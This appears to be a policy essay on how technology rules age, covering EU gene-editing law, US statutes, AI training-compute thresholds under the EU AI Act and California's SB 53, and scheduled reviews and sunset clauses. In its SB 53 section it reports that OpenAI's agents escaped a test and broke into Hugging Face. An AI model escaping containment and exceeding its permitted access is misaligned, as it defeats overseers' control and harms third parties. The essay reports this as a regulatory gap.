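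Parliament and the Council adopted replacement rules for plants on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories. Plants in the first have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law will treat them like conventional plants once authorities have confirmed that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules. Parliament also insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant plants out of the first category, according to its announcement, reprinted by Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

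The new rules apply two years after they enter into force, around mid-2028. That is ten years after the court's ruling and 16 years after CRISPR. An industry coalition quoted in ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) counts more than eight years of negotiations. But the Commission proposed the law only in July 2023, so about five of those years passed before legislators had a text to negotiate. The legislative procedure took 35 months, well above the EU average of 20.

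The law still has no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2024, revised since the vote). The 2001 definition still applies to them.

The harm is difficult to measure because nobody can count the plants that European breeders never developed, though low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize are on sale or well advanced outside the EU. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) argue that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders when it relaxed the rules. In their view, the old directive was doing its job by holding back new techniques until they had a safety record. Better forecasting of the technology wouldn't have settled this disagreement, which is about how much proof of safety a new technique needs.

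### What three failures can't prove

The speed of correction in these cases depended heavily on who had to act:

| Rule | When its assumption looked wrong | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on encryption keys | July 1998 | Agency rule, January 2000 | 1.5 years |
| 180-day line for email | 2004 | Court ruling for four states, December 2010 | more than 6 years |
| EU definition of GMOs | 2012 | New law for plants, June 2026 | 14 years |

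The starting dates are debatable. Scientists had warned for twenty years that 56-bit keys were weak, so the first correction could look much slower if counted from those warnings. The order is still plausible, because one agency can change its own rule more easily than a parliament can agree on a new law.

We can't tell from these three cases how often rules fail, because they were chosen for having failed. Three failures would be one in ten if legislators wrote 30 rules of this kind, but one in a thousand if they wrote 3,000. We also can't conclude that defining a rule by a technique or a number makes it fail without knowing how many such rules last and how many general ones don't.

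Some precise rules last a long time. Posted speed limits, for example, have survived enormous changes in cars. In 1995 Montana tried a general rule instead, requiring only that daytime drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. The state's supreme court struck down the requirement as too vague in 1998, and Montana returned to a numerical limit.

A fairer test would follow every technology law that a legislature passed in a given period, whether or not it became notorious. Two laws from October 1986 allow a very small version of that test. Congress enacted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act five days before it passed the email statute, and the earlier law used general language about "authorization" instead of a number of days.

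### The case for old, general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should usually resist writing new laws for new technologies. General law on negligence, fraud, property and contract already covers most of the harm they cause, and courts can adapt it case by case. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies can influence what they write. Once a detailed rule is in place, slow procedures make it hard to correct.

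Elevators are one of Dickinson's main examples. When passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, courts mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

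Defamation law has also been adaptable. A publisher can be liable for a false and damaging statement that nobody intended to write, as in a 1983 Georgia case about a misprinted phone book advertisement. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that courts can treat a chatbot's false claims the same way, by asking whether the company designed the product carelessly or left a statement up after learning it was false.

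The email case also supports this argument. The court in *Warshak* relied on the Fourth Amendment to correct a 1986 statute. The amendment's ban on unreasonable searches dates from 1791 and doesn't mention any particular technology.

But Dickinson's examples have a selection problem of their own, because they are mostly general laws that proved adequate. Even the elevator example is mixed. General law covered elevators, but one early court dismissed an injured person's claim against the manufacturer because the two had no contract. Some of the detailed statutes, meanwhile, required safety clutches and automatic doors.

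### What general wording costs

Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study of a law that went wrong. Congress wrote it with hackers in mind, when few people used computers. The Act made it a crime to access certain computers "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorised access. Later amendments extended it to essentially any device connected to the internet and allowed private lawsuits.

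Once most office workers used computers under rules set by their employers, someone who checked personal email at work might have exceeded their authorised access and committed a federal crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Companies used the law in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge. Appeals courts disagreed for years about what exceeding authorised access meant.

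The Supreme Court settled the main question only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled six to three that people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

Dickinson uses the case as a warning against sweeping laws about new technology, but it is at least as good a warning about general wording. The law's central idea was trespass, one of the old concepts that Dickinson wants courts to rely on. Its language was flexible enough to cover technologies that Congress had never imagined, and this flexibility created the uncertainty. The Supreme Court took 35 years to clarify the general standard, while an appeals court took 24 to reject the numerical line in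 the email statute. Two laws are far too few to rank the approaches, but they don't suggest that laws with general wording are corrected faster.

Dickinson acknowledges the trade-off between precise rules and general standards, which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described in 1992. A precise rule costs more to write because officials have to work out its content in advance, while a general standard costs more to follow and enforce because companies, lawyers and courts have to work out what it means each time. The effort spent on a precise rule may be wasted if the technology changes before many disputes arise, but when thousands of companies face the same question every day, it is usually cheaper to answer it once.

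General law also depends on decided cases, and the technology may change before courts have decided enough of them. In 2018 a driver in California died after a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier. The family sued the following year, claiming the system was defectively designed, while Tesla blamed the driver's inattention. Tesla settled in 2024, just before the trial, so six years after the crash the case had given carmakers and drivers no ruling to go by.

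Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which Dickinson considers an advantage, since by then the facts are known. Waiting works reasonably well when a chatbot defames someone, because the company can correct the answer and compensate the victim. It works badly when the damage would exceed what a company could pay, or when many small causes make it impossible to prove who was responsible.

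## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers who want AI developers to take precautions before anyone is hurt need a way to identify the relevant models in advance. Since 2023, most of them have used a training-compute threshold. How long a threshold stays useful depends on how quickly chips, budgets, training methods and laws change.

### 10²⁵ in Europe, 10²⁶ in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. A company that was training a model with more compute than this, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower.

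The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it.

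California's SB 53 returned to the 10²⁶ threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their risk framework and regularly send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

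Illinois and a draft federal bill adopted the same threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a second test based on the cost of training, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording.

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The order's main threshold therefore never applied to a publicly available model, although xAI may have had to report Grok 3 during training.

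### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training with more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. Compute is also easy to quantify, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can partly check the figure against the cloud company's records. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold also excludes most small developers without an explicit exemption.

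Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to base any demanding safeguards on the results. How much harm a mistake does then depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses little by sending a notification, but could lose months to a compulsory audit.

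Compute correlates most strongly with capability among models that one developer has trained in the same way. The correlation is weaker across companies and years because training methods differ, but any law with a fixed compute threshold has to work across both.

### More models above the line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would be above 60 by December 2026.

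Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90 per cent confidence that 103 to 306 models would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 the 10²⁶ threshold. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those two figures would put about 56 models above 10²⁶ in 2028, towards the low end of Kumar and Manning's range.

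Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. The Center for Data Innovation thinks that lawmakers meant to cover a handful of systems, and that a law covering a couple of hundred would impose exceptional duties on ordinary models. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because 200 others can do the same. It might become less dangerous if defences improve, but someone would have to show that they had. Counting models also exaggerates the burden, since a few large companies produce many of them and can reuse most of their safety procedures.

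### Capable models below it

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

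McCandlish gave no total for any model. In the same thread, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fall below the line and the larger Mythos and Fable models fall above it. Nesov had earlier estimated the training compute of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶, which was at least three times too high if the new guess is right. The leading companies keep their compute secret, so counts of models above a threshold rely partly on similar outside estimates and may also be too high.

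Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic presumably counts as a frontier developer because of its larger models, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold.

McCandlish also blamed SB 53's reliance on 10²⁶ FLOP for a more serious gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A lower compute threshold might not have closed the gap, because SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, as reported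 by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check that belief without the rivals' figures. Still, the statement was unusual in going against the company's own interests, and it gave competitors information that Anthropic had previously kept secret.

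The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN called it really bad news for these agreements because a developer could train a frontier model on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 2026 methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

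### How long a tenfold margin lasts

This table sets the growth rates for chips, training methods and the largest training runs side by side:

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to use up a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that a fixed chip budget buys | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency, lower estimate | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency, higher estimate | 3× | 2.1 years |
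| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | 1.4 years |

The 5.8-year figure applies to a developer whose chip budget never rises, such as a university laboratory. If its largest affordable training run is now a tenth of the threshold, better chips alone will allow it to reach the threshold in about 5.8 years. Regulators can't use this figure to predict when the leading companies will get there, because most of the growth in those companies' training compute comes from spending more.

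The 3.1 and 2.1 years are how long it takes before an ability that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP requires only 10²⁵. Some developers may still lack that ability by then, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The threefold rate is less certain, since it comes from running costs.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach a threshold ten times their present size after 1.4 years. This figure is relevant if lawmakers set the threshold above every existing model and want to know when the first one will cross it. Ordinary developers will cross it later. The first crossing can also come later than the growth rate implies, because the size of the largest run increases in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the order's limit. At fivefold annual growth, some model should have reached 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, in March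 2024, but none did until Grok 3 in February 2025.

A regulator worried about who can afford a capability has to combine two of these rates. If chips give 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year and training methods become 2.1 to 3 times as efficient, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls tenfold in 1.5 to 2 years, and a fixed compute threshold does not account for that fall.

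The table also shows that lawmakers have to decide what a threshold is for before anyone can say whether it is out of date. They would have to raise it fivefold every year to keep covering only the few largest training runs, but lower it by a factor of 2.1 to 3 every year to keep covering the same abilities. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ under the first policy and between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁵ under the second, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

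Anthropic's proposal fits the second policy. Just over three years passed between Executive Order 14110 and McCandlish's statement. If training methods became 2.1 times as efficient each year, they improved about tenfold in that time, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2026 covers roughly the abilities that 10²⁶ would have covered in 2023. If efficiency tripled each year, the equivalent threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴. Both conversions are uncertain because no model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and nobody knew what one could do.

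### Distilled models and longer answers

Distillation lets a developer get around the threshold without discovering anything new. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a company uses a 500-billion-weight model to generate a trillion tokens, then trains a 70-billion-weight model on them. Generating the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10²³, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in all. That is a seventh of the European threshold and a seventieth of the American one. The total excludes the training of the larger model, which could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

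The recitals to the EU AI Act count compute used to generate training data, so the smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate the trillion tokens, but not the compute used to train the large model. California's definition includes the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, which probably covers a compressed version of a large model. It seems not to cover a new model that learned from the large one's outputs. New York's original text addressed this case in the only provision among these laws that named distillation, but the amendments removed it.

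A regulator concerned with one dangerous skill has reason to worry about the smaller model if it matches the larger one in that skill, even though it usually won't match it in everything.

The other gap is that neither threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps uses about a hundred times as much compute on a question as one that answers in 1,000. A company could therefore release a model below the threshold and later make it considerably more capable by letting it work longer, without any new training to report.

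Including compute at the time of use in a threshold would be difficult, because much of it depends on what customers ask for, and a developer can't add that up in advance for millions of users. Safety testers can at least measure what the model does when they give it a generous amount of compute.

### Who can change the number

Each of these laws came with a way to revise the threshold, or lost one on the way to adoption.

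| Measure | Who could change the threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | The Commerce Secretary | Revoked before the department finished its rule |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Still 10²⁵ in August 2026 |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, earlier version | The Attorney General, by regulation | Removed before adoption |
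| SB 53, final version | The legislature, after a yearly report | First report due by 1 January 2027 |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission the strongest working power in the table. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Even with time for consultation, an amendment should take much less than the 20 months an average EU law takes.

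The Commission has been slow to use this power. It could have changed the threshold from August 2024 but had not done so two years later. One plausible explanation is that the opposing drifts call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold would relieve developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it could also exempt efficient models that are still near it. Lowering it would cover those efficient models along with many harmless ones. The Commission can postpone this choice by deciding case by case, accepting rebuttals for models above the threshold and designating individual models below it. This is manageable with a few dozen models but would be much harder with 300.

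California gave its officials less power. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required yearly regulations to update the definition of a covered model, starting by January 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes.

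The report must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested parties, and whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them. It must also consider how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over most alternatives, so the department may well recommend keeping compute as the metric but changing the threshold.

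Timing is also a problem. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. It can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. But if the legislature then needs a year to act, as it did for SB 53, a new definition would apply from January 2028. If methods become 2.1 to 3 times as efficient each year, they would by then be 3.2 to 5.7 times as efficient as when comments closed.

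ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

Political pressure has so far moved faster than the scheduled review. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a separate study of the state's AI safety laws in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). By 18 November the study had recommended measures including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order dangerous models shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations aren't law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom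 America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Relative limits, company size and capability tests

A threshold could move automatically with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a fairly steady workload for a regulator.

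The rule would be hard to apply while companies keep their compute secret, because each developer's status would depend on a rival's figures. It would also make the efficiency problem worse. If the largest run in 2026 used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁶, and most of that year's Claude models would be exempt, including some that had advanced the frontier. A relative limit suits a regulator that can handle only a certain number of cases, but it tracks dangerous abilities poorly because they remain dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

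In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead of the model, using a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The company's duties would then cover everything it builds, including distilled models and models that only its own staff use. This deals well with the McCandlish problem, since Anthropic would be covered however little compute a given Claude model needed. SB 53 also has a company-size test, set at $500 million in revenue, but it only adds duties for companies that have already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It therefore can't cover a rich company whose models all stay below that threshold.

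Financial measures can also be misleading. A new laboratory may have plenty of capital but no revenue, and efficiency gains let small companies do more, as Magic's report of matching a leading open-weight model with a fiftieth of the compute suggests. Dollar limits also become outdated. A $500 million limit on yearly compute and infrastructure spending would have exempted Anthropic in 2023, but by 2026 the company was spending almost twenty times that in a single quarter. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several tests, including valuation, capital raised, research spending and staff numbers. It also has a 10²⁶ threshold that a commission could adjust and a separate capability requirement. Combining tests makes the law harder to escape than any single test would, but a company would need more legal advice to know whether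 it was covered.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal testing centre, to develop a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. The AI Act already takes part of this approach. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and treats compute only as grounds for presuming that a model has them.

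Capability tests only work on a model that already exists, so a developer can't know before training whether the law will apply. A duty that depends on the results also comes too late to protect the model's weights from theft during training. Tests go out of date, and they underestimate a model if the tester gives it too little time or too few tools. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss would be simpler to measure, but Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

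*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts for the governor before SB 53, recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Heim and Koessler's two stages make this easier because each metric then serves a narrower purpose. A low compute line, perhaps 10²⁵ with an exemption for small companies, could trigger only a notification and a standard set of tests. At the 2024 rate, about two new models a month would cross it. Expensive duties would depend on the test results. A company-wide duty to report serious incidents could cover models that the compute line misses, but it would cover the Hugging Face case only if legislators also widened the definition of an incident.

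## The record of rules that expire or are reviewed on schedule

Some AI laws let officials revise a compute threshold, but these powers are too new to judge. Regulators in other fields have used two similar remedies for decades. Under planned adaptation, a rule includes a duty to gather evidence and revise the rule on a schedule. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

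### Five programmes out of 32

Between 1978 and 1993, four US presidents ordered federal agencies to re-examine their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for cases where such reviews had actually happened. They collected 32 federal initiatives from a bar association report, lawyers and officials, and government-wide orders. Most concerned health, safety or the environment.

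The researchers first checked whether each initiative had taken place and had changed rules in substance. More than half failed this test. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept its promise. They then kept only programmes that had both gathered new evidence and changed rules. They dropped the highway safety agency's programme, for example, because the agency had published a series of studies on how well its past rules worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

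Five programmes were left:

- the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) reviews of air-quality standards
- aircraft safety certification, which draws on independent accident investigations
- the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) monitoring of medicines after approval
- nutrition standards for people
- nutrition standards for animals

In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, investigates air accidents but doesn't license aircraft. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them.

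McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted self-correction, and in the most prominent cases the pressure to do so came from Congress or other outsiders.

The researchers found many of their cases by asking around and may have missed others, so five out of 32 isn't a success rate. They also didn't test whether the five programmes produced better rules than ordinary procedures would have. But the six unconfirmed promises are a good reason to doubt a review clause that has no budget or enforcement.

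Even an established review schedule can lapse when its funding ends. Scientists reviewed the human nutrition standards about every five years until the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995. Since then, each review has depended on finding sponsors, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed the support of nine government agencies.

### Air-quality reviews every five years

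McCray and colleagues consider the air-quality programme the most fully developed of the five. Congress added it to the Clean Air Act in 1977 as a last-minute detail. For each of six common pollutants, EPA staff summarise the research on health effects and an outside scientific committee checks the summary. The head of EPA then decides whether to change the standard.

The US Clean Air Act requires a review of national air quality standards at least every five years. By April 2026, reviews were overdue for five of the six pollutants covered, based on dates in *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

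| Pollutant | Last review finished | Years since the review before it | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024 | 3 | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 5 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 9 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 8 | 2023 |
| Lead | 2016 | 8 | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 13 on average since 1971 | 2016 |

Reviews were supposed to begin in 1980, so EPA should have completed about seven for carbon monoxide by the end of 2010. It had completed three by 2011.

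The schedule was probably unrealistic from the start. The four EPA rules that GAO timed took 5.5 years on average, so an agency working at that speed would still be finishing one review when the next was due. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be good enough because the science moves slowly.

If EPA misses a deadline, the old standard stays in force. Citizens can sue to compel a review, and EPA began several reviews only after a court ordered it to. Jenner & Block report that nobody is now suing over the overdue reviews, because environmental groups expect the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. A deadline enforced by lawsuits therefore works only while someone who can sue wants the review.

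A review can also be quick because it gathers less advice. In 2018 EPA announced that it would speed up its reviews while disbanding a panel of specialists that had advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. The 2020 ozone review followed that change and is the only one in the table with a gap of about five years.

Still, the reviews of airborne particles have replaced the metric, which fixed rules rarely do. EPA originally measured all suspended particles, including visible black smoke. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. Congress paid for much of the later research through a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. Scientists had a reason to do the work because they knew when officials would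 need it.

McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation, and that controlling particles accounted for 90 per cent of those clean-air benefits. Particle rules would therefore account for about two-thirds of the total, though the uncertainty is very large.

### Workplace limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical the air in a workplace may contain. It adopted most of its limits in 1971, using a fast procedure available only for a short time after Congress created the agency. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA acknowledged that it had updated very few of them since, although evidence had accumulated that many were too weak. It had limits for about 470 substances, while industry estimated that some 8,300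 chemicals were in significant commercial use.

In 1989 OSHA tried to fix this all at once. It lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones, using a professional association's recommended values to choose which substances to include. To save time, it generally looked for studies that showed harm below the existing limit, then applied a safety factor where it thought one was needed, instead of calculating the risk from each chemical. It also surveyed 5,700 firms to find out whether industry could meet the new limits. OSHA estimated that the update would prevent 683 deaths a year.

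Some companies objected that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule, and some unions thought that several limits were still too weak. Both sued. They challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but a federal appeals court struck down all 428 in 1992. The court held that OSHA had to explain, for each substance, why the old limit posed a significant risk and how the evidence supported the new one. OSHA also had to show that the new limits were feasible in each industry, not just on average across broad sectors. It stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993 and formally restored the old ones in June (OSHA 1993).

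The agency tried again in 1995 with a shorter list. It picked 60 substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and issued no rule for any of them. Workers' exposure to some had already fallen, and for others a full analysis would have taken too much of the agency's staff and money. Oregon, which runs its own workplace safety programme, cut its limit for one of the seven, manganese, to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre in 2021, according to Oregon OSHA's *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit* (2021).

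OSHA's exposure limits have stayed out of date despite support for an update, because the agency can keep a 1971 limit without any new evidence but needs a full scientific and economic case to change one. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, backed an update in 2011, and industrial hygienists named it their top policy priority the following year. OSHA even publishes newer, stricter limits beside its own for employers who want to follow them voluntarily, as ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports.

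If OSHA's 1989 estimate was right, the restored limits could have caused several hundred deaths a year. The true figure was probably lower, since some industries reduced exposure on their own. Lawmakers who want an agency to update many limits together, whether for AI or another field, should specify how much evidence it needs for each one. Otherwise a court may set that standard later and throw out the whole update.

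### Seven adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments can tighten limits with far less effort. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

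The parties had adjusted the treaty seven times by 2018: in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required them to stop by 2000, and the 1992 one moved the deadline up to 1996.

Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed to five amendments between 1990 and 2016.

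The treaty had some advantages that AI rules may lack. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes arrived quickly, so governments could tighten the limits without asking people to give up refrigeration. The same voting rule might therefore not produce stricter limits where they are harder to meet. Still, the treaty shows that countries will sometimes accept binding changes without a new treaty if they have agreed beforehand on what can change and how.

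### A surveillance law with an expiry date

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

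The 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702 is the best evidence that an expiry date can force a real review. Congress made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

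But Congress may not deserve much credit for that decline, because the 2024 law wrote the FBI's own approval procedures into statute. Critics still didn't get the warrant requirement they wanted. *FISA Section 702*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes the renewal as designed to preserve the status quo.

The 2024 law had a term of only two years. When it was about to expire in April 2026, Congress extended it by ten days (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*), and later to 12 June. The House passed a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

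The deadline gave each side something to bargain with, and the dispute was only partly about surveillance. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that some Republicans held out for a warrant requirement, while Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of temporary intelligence chief. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he wouldn't approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill.

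Surveillance continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition rules, orders issued before the lapse stay in effect until they expire. The court that oversees the programme reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies could continue until March 2027. The Biden administration obtained a similar approval before the 2024 deadline, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, condemned it as a way around Congress.

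That cushion removed much of the pressure to act. A month after the lapse, Roll Call reported that lawmakers were in no rush, although they had warned that expiry would be disastrous.

On this record, the sunset clause produced one substantial revision, several extensions and a lapse that didn't stop the activity it was supposed to end. One unusually contentious law isn't enough evidence of how sunset clauses usually work. Congress might renew a less prominent law without debate or let it expire unnoticed.

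### Changes to medical devices approved in advance

The FDA reviews a medical device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve with new data. A significant change normally requires another submission to the agency.

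To avoid this, the FDA now accepts predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their possible effects and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't allow the software to learn without supervision and doesn't cover new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

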